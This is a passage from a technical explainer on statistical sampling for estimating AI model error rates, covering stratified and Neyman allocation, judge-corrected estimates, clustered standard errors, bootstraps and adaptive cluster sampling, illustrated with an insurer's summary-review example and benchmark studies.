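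The first sum is the variation within strata and the second is the variation between them. Under proportional allocation, the reviewer allocates checks to strata in proportion to their size, so nₕ = nWₕ. Substituting this into the stratified variance leaves only the first sum, divided by n. The second disappears because she has fixed the mix of strata in her sample, so it no longer varies by chance.

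The second sum divided by p(1 − p) is the correlation ρ between two outputs from the same stratum. Proportional stratification therefore has a design effect of 1 − ρ, compared with 1 + (m − 1)ρ for a sample of whole groups. When errors are concentrated in a few groups, the folder sample becomes less precise and the stratified sample more precise. If the model fails half the time on each of 12 templates, the standard error is about 2.7 points for 400 summaries from 20 folders, 0.85 for a simple random sample of 400, and 0.61 for two summaries from every folder.

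### Proportional and Neyman allocation

Types of input that always fail or never fail are unusual. Suppose instead that a tenth of the letters are faxes, and that the model fails on 21% of the faxes and 1% of everything else. The overall rate is still 3%, since 0.1 × 21% + 0.9 × 1% = 3%. The variance of a single random check splits into

0.0291 = 0.0255 (within strata) + 0.0036 (between strata)

Proportional allocation gives 40 checks to faxes and 360 to the rest. It removes the 0.0036, which is about 12% of the total.

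The reviewer can do better by checking more faxes, because their verdicts vary more. Let Sₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) be the standard deviation of a verdict in stratum h. Each stratum contributes Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ to the variance, and one more check there reduces this by about Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ². If that saving is larger in one stratum than in another, she can lower the variance by moving a check between them. No move helps once the savings are equal, which happens when nₕ is proportional to WₕSₕ:

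nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σ WₖSₖ

This is Neyman allocation, and the variance of the resulting estimate is (Σ WₕSₕ)²/n. The standard deviation is 0.407 for faxes and 0.099 for other letters. Multiplying each by its group's share gives 0.041 and 0.090, which add up to 0.130. Faxes therefore get 400 × 0.041/0.130, or about 125 checks. The variance per check falls to 0.130² = 0.0170, about 42% less than 0.0291.

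| Design | Faxes checked | Other letters checked | Design effect | Standard error (points) | Worth in independent outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sample | about 40 | about 360 | 1 | 0.85 | 400 |
| Proportional allocation | 40 | 360 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 456 |
| Neyman allocation | 125 | 275 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 686 |

The plain average of all 400 verdicts equals the weighted estimate under proportional allocation, but not under Neyman allocation, where the reviewer would expect about 26 errors among the 125 faxes and 3 among the other 275 letters. Dividing 29 by 400 gives 7.25%, more than double the true rate, because faxes make up 31% of her sample but only 10% of the traffic. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the traffic corrects this. A dashboard that averages every verdict in the review database will overstate the error rate if someone has been checking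 extra faxes.

### Where strata come from

The reviewer can stratify on anything she knows about every output before she sees the verdicts. The simplest choices are facts in the log, such as template, language, date or software version. She can also use the model's confidence in its answer, a score from an automatic judge, or groups of inputs with similar vectors, which some methods use to search for groups where the model fails. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides outputs by how confident the judge is in its own verdict.

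The confidence figures don't have to be accurate, as long as they separate outputs with different error rates. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to answer questions from MMLU-Pro and state its confidence in each answer. They sorted the answers into at most five confidence bands and simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. With proportional allocation, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample, calculated from the textbook formula. Checking equal numbers from every band gave an error of 4.56 points, much worse than not stratifying, because many of the checks went to bands that held few of the answers. Neyman allocation based on the true variances gave 2.41 points, barely better than proportional allocation.

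Gains can be much larger when the strata are based on a good predictor of the errors. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on a collection of image-recognition tasks with ten strata each. The best designs needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling on one task and about a fifth on another, but saved nothing on a third. Strata based on predicted accuracy generally did better than strata based on the images' vectors, and predictions from a larger, more accurate model did better still. Proportional allocation cuts the variance tenfold only when the strata account for 90% of it, compared with 12% in the fax example.

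Strata that have nothing to do with errors give no gain. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) showed this for language models in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using data that people had already fully labelled but revealing only a quarter of the labels to each sampling method. In one dataset, people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer from 19 question-answering systems. For most of these systems, the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) was 1.5 to 3 times as large without strata as with ten strata based on an automatic score. In eight comparisons on human preferences between answers, it was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large. The gain vanished when they built the strata from randomly shuffled scores.

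A reviewer who allocates checks proportionally can try a plausible grouping with little risk, because useless strata do little harm. Zhu (2023), in the university lectures *STAT 845*, calls proportional allocation "almost always better" than simple random sampling.

### Correcting the estimate with a judge's scores

An automatic judge can score all 200,000 summaries, while the reviewer checks only 400. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It starts with the judge's error rate for the whole population and corrects it by the average difference between human and judge verdicts in the checked sample:

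estimate = judge's rate over all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) over checked outputs

Suppose the judge flags 5% of all summaries. Among the reviewer's 400, it flags 24, or 6%, and she finds that 16 are bad, or 4%. The judge's rate was 2 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 5% − 2% = 3%. Her own figure of 4% was probably too high because her sample had a larger share of flagged summaries than the full set. The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge adds little precision.

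Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, applied this correction separately within ten strata based on the judge's scores. One of their tests, which resembles the insurer's problem, used 2,727 machine-written summaries that people had rated on whether the source document fully supported them. With 300 human ratings, the method gave an interval about as narrow as 600 ratings would have given without the judge.

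The main comparison didn't include strata on their own, so most of that gain may come from the strata rather than the correction. Liu and colleagues tested a fitted correction with and without score strata. Without strata, it cut the mean squared error by 5–38% in the eight preference comparisons. With ten strata, it raised the error by 3–9%, because each stratum had too few labels to fit the correction reliably. Even the best possible linear correction, which they calculated from the complete labels, would have reduced the error by only 1–5% across all the data. The two methods overlap because both deal with samples that contain too many flagged summaries, and the reviewer can't draw such a sample if she stratifies by the judge's score.

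If she does use a correction, the best strata change. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) shows that strata then help when the judge's mistakes differ between them, whether or not the model's error rate does. Suppose the judge misses many bad summaries of faxes but is accurate on typed letters. Faxes should then be a separate stratum, even if the model fails equally often on both. Neyman allocation then uses the standard deviation of the difference between human and judge verdicts.

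Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the question around and asks how many human ratings a study needs. The answer depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. To match the precision of n* human ratings, a study with N judge ratings needs n human ratings, where

N/n* = 1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − R²)

With R² = 0.7 and 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human ratings can give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. Each additional judge rating helps less, and the number of human ratings needed can never fall below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60.

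In Kim's calculations, stratifying modestly reduces the number of human ratings needed. In one example, two groups have 500 outputs each, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The design that needs the fewest human ratings uses 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Kim compares this with a design that needs 195, but that design oversamples the group where the judge is more reliable. Sampling both groups at the same rate would need about 102 by the same formula, so the reduction is about 8%. The largest reduction Kim reports over equal rates is 12.9%. The formula assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups, so it leaves out the differences in variability that make Neyman allocation so useful for faxes.

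### Unequal chances within a stratum

Neyman allocation gives every fax the same chance of selection, though some may be much more likely to be wrong than others. Importance sampling gives outputs that look likely to be wrong a higher chance of selection, then weights each verdict to compensate. If a letter had three times the average chance of selection, a mistake in it counts as a third of a mistake. Stratified importance sampling applies this method separately within each stratum.

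Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested the combination of stratification and importance sampling on six datasets with conventional classifiers. The table shows how many times smaller its mean squared error was than that of simple random sampling.

| Dataset | Outputs checked | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
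| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer diagnoses | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Private business data | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Private business data | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

On MNIST, stratifying by the digit the model predicted gave no gain, because the predicted digit was a poor guide to where the model failed. Importance sampling did very well there, where the model's error rate was only 1%. Combining the two methods isn't always best. On a smaller set of digits with 80 checks, the combination was 2.2 times better than random sampling, compared with 3.4 for importance sampling alone. Some of these differences could be due to chance. The paper also selected these settings from a larger grid, and a reviewer who hasn't yet seen any verdicts wouldn't know which to pick.

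Importance sampling is risky when the model makes mistakes on outputs that look safe. A mistaken output with a tenth of the average chance of selection usually isn't sampled, but it counts as ten mistakes when it is. As with the folder samples, most estimates are too low and a few are far too high.

The choice of comparison also affects how good these methods look. Liu and colleagues tested RobustASI, which picks individual outputs using scores and a small initial sample. It beat a version of itself that gave every output an equal chance of selection for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it beat plain proportional stratified sampling for only 4.

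### Confident errors and wrong guesses

Neyman allocation requires standard deviations that the reviewer doesn't know. Suppose she guesses the fax error rate correctly but, because the model is nearly always confident about other letters, believes it gets only 1 in 10,000 of them wrong, when the true rate is 1 in 100. She then assigns 328 checks to faxes and only 72 to the other 90% of the traffic. The standard error rises to 1.08 points, compared with 0.85 for a simple random sample. In almost half of such samples, the 72 letters contain no mistakes, which would seem to confirm her guess.

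Self-consistent errors make this danger realistic, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will often look confident. For one question-answering system, Liu and colleagues found that the automatic scores in the top stratum were almost all close to 1, but people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. An allocation based on the scores cut that stratum's checks from 25 to 5, which made its contribution to the variance about six times as large. The overall mean squared error rose by 72%. For another system, the five lowest strata contained no variation, so moving checks out of them halved the mean squared error. Across the 19 systems, the allocation helped 13 and hurt 6. Fogliato and colleagues also found that Neyman allocation based on guessed variances could do worse than simple random sampling.

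Proportional allocation protects against this, because confident outputs still get their full share of checks. Both groups of researchers recommend it as the default. In the fax example, averaging the proportional allocation with the reviewer's badly guessed one also works well. She then checks 184 faxes and 216 other letters, and the standard error is 0.68 points, close to the best possible 0.65. Liu and colleagues got a similar result by making the automatic scores less extreme, which moved most allocations closer to proportional and reduced the error in 20 of 27 cases.

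### Pilot samples

The reviewer could also measure the variation first, using the two-stage design that Choi and colleagues describe. She checks about 10 outputs from each stratum, estimates the standard deviations, and uses them to allocate the remaining checks. Ten clean outputs would give a standard deviation of zero, and the stratum would get no further checks. To prevent this, the method adds half an error and half a correct answer to each stratum's count, so ten clean outputs give an estimated error rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%.

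She can't simply average the pilot with the later checks, because the estimated error rate would be too low on average. A stratum gets few later checks if its pilot happens to contain no errors and many if it happens to contain several, so the later checks dilute a pilot error rate that is too high by chance more than one that is too low. Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by using the pilot results only for the pilot outputs themselves and estimating the rest of the stratum from the later checks.

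That removes the bias but wastes information. When Liu and colleagues tried the same kind of estimate with allocations learned from a pilot, it did worse than proportional allocation for all 19 question-answering systems. Averaging all the checks did better than proportional allocation for 14 of them, but it had a bias of up to 1.8 percentage points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 75–91% of the time. A pilot therefore seems hard to justify for a single audit of 400 outputs. An insurer that audits every month can use last month's verdicts instead, at no extra cost.

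Old verdicts can also be misleading. If a study assumes Kim's R² of 0.7 but the true value is 0.4, its 65 human ratings are equivalent to only about 106 ratings, rather than the expected 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R².

### Rare strata

A good estimate of the overall rate doesn't guarantee a useful estimate for each stratum. Under proportional allocation, a language that makes up 1% of the letters gets 4 of the 400 checks. If all 4 are clean, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 53%.

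A minimum quota solves this with a modest loss of overall precision. If the reviewer checks 50 letters in that language and all are clean, the bound falls to about 6%. That leaves 350 checks for the other letters instead of 396, which raises the overall standard error by at most about 6%. She must still give the language a weight of 1% in the overall estimate.

Quotas use up many of the available labels when there are many strata. Liu and colleagues describe an audit with 100 labels and 40 strata, 30 of which got only two labels each. Using half as many strata gave a more accurate estimate. Small strata also make intervals unreliable, because a few matching verdicts can make a stratum appear to have no variation. For one system with 100 labels and a score-based allocation, 95% intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time. Merging small strata usually helps, and Liu and colleagues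 suggest five to ten score strata as a starting point.

### Reweighting after the draw

A reviewer who has already drawn a simple random sample can still use strata, by weighting the verdicts afterwards. This is post-stratification. Suppose her 400 letters happen to include 52 faxes, 11 of them with bad summaries, and 348 other letters, 3 of them with bad summaries. The plain average is 14/400, or 3.5%. Weighting the two groups by their true shares gives

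0.1 × 11/52 + 0.9 × 3/348 = 2.9%

In the fax example, post-stratification cuts the variance by about 11%, almost as much as the 12% from proportional allocation. It can't match Neyman allocation, because it doesn't change which letters she checks.

The same calculation can estimate the error rate when traffic changes. If faxes rise from 10% of the letters in October to 20% in December, the October rates imply a December error rate of 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%. The reviewer needs only the new shares, which are in the log. But the calculation assumes that the model still fails on 21% of faxes and 1% of other letters. If December's faxes are mostly storm claims with handwritten notes, the reviewer has to check a new sample to find the new rate. Fogliato and colleagues warn that predictions of a model's accuracy may also become less reliable on unfamiliar data, which shrinks the gain from proportional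 strata and can make Neyman allocation much less precise.

Stratified sampling also requires at least one check in every stratum, and two to estimate the variation within it. For the insurer, that means opening all 200 folders, which the reviewer hoped to avoid by opening only 20.

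## Cluster sampling and standard errors that allow for clusters

Opening a folder in a log takes seconds, so the insurer's reviewer gains little by skipping 180 of them. In other jobs, the first check in a group takes much longer than the rest. Suppose the insurer's model also answers staff questions about commercial policies, each of which fills a hundred-page file. The reviewer needs 50 minutes to read a file and can then check each answer about it in 5 minutes. Tests of AI agents are similar, because someone has to set up a computer environment before checking what the agent did in it. Cluster sampling suits these jobs. The reviewer draws some files at random, checks several answers about each, and leaves the other files unopened.

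The drawback is that checks in the same cluster tend to give the same result. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of AI agents that use computers, makes several checks on each task. All 15 models failed one to three checks on a task less often than they would have if checks failed independently, and more often passed every check or failed at least four.

### The best number of checks per cluster

Let c₁ be the cost of opening a cluster and c₂ the cost of each check inside it. Then k clusters with m checks each cost k(c₁ + mc₂). With the design effect, the variance of the estimated error rate is

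[p(1 − p)/(km)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = [p(1 − p)/k] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

More checks per cluster shrink only the part with (1 − ρ)/m. For a fixed budget, k is the budget divided by c₁ + mc₂, so the variance is proportional to

(c₁ + mc₂) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = c₁ρ + c₂(1 − ρ) + mc₂ρ + c₁(1 − ρ)/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

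m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Zhou and colleagues' rule for repeated runs has the same form, with inputs as the clusters. For the policy files, c₁/c₂ is 10, so the best number of answers per file is about 9 if ρ is 0.1 and about 2 if ρ is 0.74. The table shows what the reviewer can do in 100 hours.

| Answers checked per file | Files read | Answers checked | Worth in independent answers if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.74 |
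| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 182 | 115 |
| 9 | 63 | 567 | 315 | 82 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 169 | 27 |

She doesn't need to know ρ precisely. If it is 0.1, checking 5 answers per file instead of 9 would still give her the equivalent of 286 independent answers, and checking 20 would give her 276. A large error matters more. If she plans for 0.1 and the true value is 0.74, she gets the equivalent of 82 independent answers when she could have had 115.

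### A clustered standard error by hand

After checking the answers, the reviewer needs a standard error that allows for the files. The formula that Miller recommends doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. If s is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and s̄ is the overall error rate in the sample, the formula is

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over clusters of (Σ within the cluster of (s − s̄))² ]

The inner sum is the number of errors in a cluster minus the number expected at the overall rate. Suppose she checks three answers in each of four files and finds 4 errors in 12, a rate of one third. The expected number is then one error per file.

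| File | Errors found | Errors expected | Difference | Difference squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | +2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 6, so the clustered standard error is √6/12, or 20.4 percentage points. The textbook formula gives √((1/3 × 2/3)/12), or 13.6 points. The squares grow when errors are concentrated in a few files, and they would all have been zero if every file had contained exactly one error.

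The formula tends to underestimate the standard error when there are few clusters. It measures each file's difference from the average of the same four files, and that average is closer to them than the true rate is. With k clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (k − 1)/k of the true variance. Multiplying the estimated variance by 4/3 corrects this and raises the standard error to 23.6 points. Four files also give only a rough estimate of how much files differ, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. The t distribution, which allows for this, gives 3.18. The 95% interval is then 33% plus or minus 75 points, which covers every possible error rate.

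With a single cluster, the number of errors found always equals the number expected from the estimated error rate, so the formula gives a standard error of zero no matter how uncertain the estimate is.

Anglin shows how much the number of clusters matters with an example of 400 hand-labelled texts, an accuracy of 90% and a ρ of 0.1. The 95% margin of error is 4.3 points with 10 texts per person and 9.3 points with 50. The design effect alone would give a margin of about 7.1 points with 50 texts per person, and most of the remaining increase comes from the correction for having only eight people.

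### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. A program draws four files at random from the reviewer's four, with replacement, so it might draw A, C, C and D. It keeps all three answers from each file drawn and calculates the error rate. It repeats the whole process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of these error rates form the interval.

In this example, the simulated error rates have a standard deviation of 20.4 percentage points, the same as the uncorrected clustered standard error. The interval runs from 0% to 75%. The cluster bootstrap also understates the uncertainty when there are few clusters, because it can only reuse the files in the sample.

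In the hierarchical bootstrap, the program draws a file and then also redraws the answers within it. This counts some of the variation twice, because each file's error rate already reflects which answers happened to be wrong. With a ρ of 0.1, the extra step raises the estimated variance by about 22% when each file has 30 answers and by about 50% when it has three.

The hierarchical bootstrap's wider intervals can be useful. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts from each, 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true value 91.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. With about three texts per person, the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary, and the cluster bootstrap was the better choice. Both versions added an imaginary person with one text classified correctly and one incorrectly, which prevents an interval of zero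 width when a small sample contains no errors.

Intervals that ignored the grouping and treated all the texts as independent did much worse. With about 30 texts per person, they contained the true value only about 65% of the time. But when Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole population, the same kind of interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at every value of ρ tested, as theory predicts for a random sample.

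### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model, such as the beta-binomial, gives each file its own error rate. Bowyer and colleagues fit the beta-binomial with a program that draws thousands of candidate pairs of p and ρ from a prior distribution and weights each pair by how probable the observed errors are under it. For the four files, the pair p = 1/3 and ρ = 0.5 gets 5.4 times the weight of the pair p = 1/3 and ρ = 0. The interval for p is the middle 95% of its weighted values.

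Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with the questions in groups. The hierarchical model was the only method they compared that gave correct coverage at every size. The textbook interval and the interval based on the clustered standard error both had incorrect coverage in the smaller tests. Small tests are common because expert questions are expensive. FrontierMath, for example, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

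The comparison favours the hierarchical model, because the simulated data came from the same distributions that the model assumes. Its prior also favours strong clustering. Bowyer and colleagues set ρ = 1/(1 + d), where d follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so ρ has a 63% probability of being above 0.5 and only about one chance in 8,000 of being below 0.1. RACE-H's ρ of at most 0.09 would be almost impossible under that prior. With many clusters, the data would outweigh the prior, but with only a few clusters of weakly related questions, the interval would probably be too wide. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of the true accuracy, and the Bayesian intervals generally covered it at least as well as the textbook ones.

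They knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian alternative for small clustered tests. Anglin's adjusted Wilson interval is now one, and it worked with as few as five people.

### What happens with ten templates instead of a hundred

All of these methods use the clusters in the sample to estimate how much clusters differ, apart from whatever information a prior adds. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used real model outputs to test whether results from elsewhere could supply this information.

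One of the tests was GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills them with different names and numbers. A small mathematics model from Alibaba made 64 attempts at each problem, and each simulated test used 16 of them. Every simulated test had 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty, and only the number of templates differed between designs. Qiu drew 1,000 tests of each design and measured how much the model's average score varied across them.

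| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage when ignoring templates | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary 95% intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the actual spread of scores more than tripled. With ten templates, two versions of a model could easily differ by 10 points through chance alone.

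Qiu then estimated ρ from problems based on 15 other school questions, and got a typical value of 0.74. For ten problems per template, this means multiplying the ordinary standard error by

√(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77

The wider intervals contained the true score 93% of the time on questions not used to estimate ρ, compared with 54% before the correction. They did better than the cluster bootstrap because ten templates, divided among three levels of difficulty, are too few to give a good estimate of how much templates vary.

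### Forty programming tasks from one or two repositories

SWE-bench Verified is a test in which AI systems fix 500 real software problems from 12 code repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 systems to simulate tests of 40 tasks. Tasks from the same repository have much less in common than problems from one template, and the median ρ was only about 0.034. Even so, the standard deviation of the score rose from 7.1 points for 40 random tasks to 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. Qiu calculated that the 40 tasks from two repositories gave as much information as about 26 random ones.

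The cluster bootstrap had 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With one repository, every resample consists of the same tasks, so the interval has no width. With two, the interval runs from one repository's success rate to the other's, so it contains the true score only if one rate is above that score and the other is below, which should happen about half the time.

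Borrowing ρ from other systems also worked here. Qiu estimated it from ten randomly chosen systems and used it to widen the intervals of the other 119, which brought coverage to 94–95%, even with a single repository. Three earlier systems were nearly as good as ten for predicting how much the score would vary.

These predictions describe a typical system. In most of the systems, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, so a borrowed value can be far from the correct one for a particular system. Qiu cautions that ρ is specific to each combination of model and test. The insurer's reviewer could borrow it from last month's checks of the same model, and should estimate it again after a model update.

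### Corrections for a small pool of clusters

Opening 20 of only 200 folders gives a slightly smaller standard error than the design effect implies. More generally, if there are K clusters with M outputs each, and the reviewer draws k clusters and checks m outputs in each, the variance is approximately

(1 − k/K) × σ_b²/k + (1 − m/M) × σ_w²/(km)

where σ_b² is the variance of error rates between clusters and σ_w² is the average variance within them. If she opens every cluster, the first part disappears and the design becomes a stratified sample.

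Without this correction, Qiu's predictions for SWE-bench were 25–35% too high. Only ten repositories in SWE-bench Verified have at least five tasks, so a test with five tasks from each of eight repositories uses most of them, and the correction removes 80% of the variance between repositories. The standard deviation for such a test was 4% lower than for 40 random tasks, whose mix of repositories varies by chance.

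On GSM-Symbolic, the uncorrected predictions were 13–21% too low. The formula predicted that scores would vary 2.77 times as much with 10 templates as with 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The test with 100 templates used a large share of the pool, which made its scores unusually stable. Correcting for this raised the predicted ratio to 3.49. The match is this close at the median over 20 ways of dividing the data, but individual predictions were off by as much as 16%.

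A test designer can use such predictions before running anything. If she wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points from 100 GSM-Symbolic problems, 50 templates with two problems each are enough. If she has only 20 templates, doubling the problems per template from 5 to 10 would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. But estimating ρ took 2,560 runs of the model, more than the 1,600 that a single test takes, so a separate study of ρ is worthwhile only if she will use the result for many tests. If she already has results from the same test, she can estimate ρ from them without new runs.

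### Biased scores and misleading fits

Qiu drew repositories with equal probability although some contain many more tasks than others, so the scores averaged 3 to 4 points below the systems' true success rates on all 500 tasks. Weighting the tasks by difficulty afterwards removed most of the bias and reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points. A designer can avoid this bias by selecting clusters with probability proportional to their size and checking the same number of outputs in each, so that every output has the same chance of entering the sample.

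The borrowed correction failed for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Estimates of ρ for this score ranged from 0 to 0.61, depending on which questions Qiu used. The widened intervals had 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Estimating ρ from 24 questions instead of 15 raised these figures to 88% and 82%. The correction may have failed because pass@16 reduces 16 attempts to one yes-or-no result per problem, which leaves little information about how templates differ. Qiu recommends labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

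Qiu also found a flaw in an earlier version of the experiment. Each school question had templates at two or three levels of difficulty, and dividing the templates within each level had put versions of the same question on both sides of the split. The main results hardly changed after Qiu fixed this, but coverage for pass@16 with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. The insurer could make the same mistake by treating two editions of one form as unrelated templates.

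A design effect that predicts the variance correctly doesn't prove that a shared source caused the errors. Qiu divided MATH-500's competition problems into 35 cells by subject and difficulty, and simulated tests that took every problem from 12 of the cells. The design effect predicted that the variance of the scores would be 3.14 times that of an ordinary sample, and it was 2.87 times. Widening the intervals accordingly raised coverage from 58% to 95%. The extra variance arose because some tests happened to contain harder cells than others. When Qiu kept the mix of cells fixed, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. The formula fits any grouping that explains differences in results. An analyst has to hold difficulty and subject constant to find out whether templates or repositories matter in themselves. For SWE-bench, allowing for difficulty lowered the median ρ to 0.012.

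### Checking the neighbours of each failure

Most reviewers who find a bad summary want to look at similar ones next. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) introduces a sampling method that does this for things that are rare and clustered, such as endangered birds or mineral deposits. The surveyor starts with a random sample of sites. Whenever a site meets a set condition, such as containing a bird, the surveyor also checks its neighbours, then the neighbours of any neighbour that meets the condition, and so on. In one illustration, an initial sample of 10 squares on a map of 400 grew to 45.

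The plain average of all the sites checked is biased, because each member of a group gives the surveyor another way to find the whole group. Suppose a model gives five answers about each of 200 documents and gets all five wrong for 6 of the documents. Its error rate is 30/1,000, or 3%. A reviewer draws 40 answers at random, and whenever one is wrong, she checks the other four about that document. The share of wrong answers in her final sample will average about 12%.

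One of Thompson's corrections divides each group's total by the group's chance of being found. A guide from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, PNNL's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, writes the estimate as

(1/N) × Σ yₖ/αₖ, where αₖ = 1 − C(N − xₖ, n₁)/C(N, n₁)

Here N is the size of the population, n₁ is the size of the initial sample, xₖ is the number of units in group k, yₖ is their total, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example, the initial sample of 40 has a 0.185 chance of including at least one of a bad document's five answers. Each bad document she finds therefore counts as 5/0.185, or about 27 wrong answers. If she finds one, her estimate is 2.7%, and if she finds two, it is 5.4%. Over many samples, the estimates average 3%.

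The extra checks make her estimate hardly any more precise. Its standard error is 2.54 points with an average of 44 checks, compared with 2.51 for a simple random sample of 44 answers. The reason is clearer from another of Thompson's estimators, which replaces the value of each initial unit with the average for its group. *Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution* (2021) describes this as flattening the population locally, which leaves its overall average unchanged. Flattening reduces the variance only when values differ within a group. If the reviewer scores answers only as right or wrong, and follows up only wrong ones, every answer in a group already has the value 1, so the estimate is just the error rate in her initial sample.

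The method can help when the quantity varies within groups. Thompson's smallest example has five sites in a row with the values 1, 0, 2, 10 and 1,000, an initial sample of two, and a rule to check the neighbours of any site with a value of at least 5. If the surveyor draws the sites with 1 and 10, the rule leads to the sites with 2 and 1,000. The site with a value of 1 has a 0.4 chance of selection, and the pair with 10 and 1,000 has a 0.7 chance of being found. The estimated average is

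(1/0.4 + 1,010/0.7)/5 = 289.1

The site with a value of 2 doesn't count here. It is an edge unit, which means it borders a group but doesn't meet the condition itself. The surveyor counts an edge unit only if it was in the initial sample, because someone who draws only that site can't see the group beside it and so can't work out the site's full chance of selection.

*Bipartite incidence graph sampling* (Zhang and Oğuz-Alper, 2020) lists the estimates for all ten possible initial samples. The estimates average 202.6, the true value, and their variance is about 17,400. Thompson gives a variance of about 24,400 for a simple random sample of the same average size. A reviewer counting the mistakes in long reports might see a similar reduction in variance if a few reports had far more mistakes than their neighbours.

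For right-or-wrong verdicts, the main benefit is having more failures to study. In the document example, the reviewer finds an average of 5.5 wrong answers, compared with 1.2 in her initial sample. She has to decide beforehand which outputs count as neighbours, and *Model-based Inference for Rare and Clustered Populations from Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (2020) notes that this takes some prior knowledge of how the population is structured. She also can't predict how many checks she will need. If neighbours are letters on the same template, a single bad summary could mean she has to check 1,000. If she stops early, she may not learn the group's size, which she needs to calculate the chance of finding the group.

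### Related searches for AI failures

No published study seems to use adaptive cluster sampling on AI outputs. The most similar is probably *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates the error rates of language models that rarely fail. Its program runs a batch of test inputs, identifies where the failures are concentrated, and draws more of the next batch from there. After several rounds, it corrects for the uneven selection with importance weights. It also draws some inputs from the original distribution, which limits the size of the weights. If a tenth of the inputs come from that distribution, no weight can exceed ten.

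Other methods search near known failures but don't estimate how common failures are. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (2023) searches an unlabeled collection for groups of misclassified items that lie close together. *ProbeLLM* (2026) writes new questions for a language model and sorts the resulting errors into groups. It found more groups for models with higher error rates (correlation 0.86). But it wrote its questions to expose failures, so those error rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.
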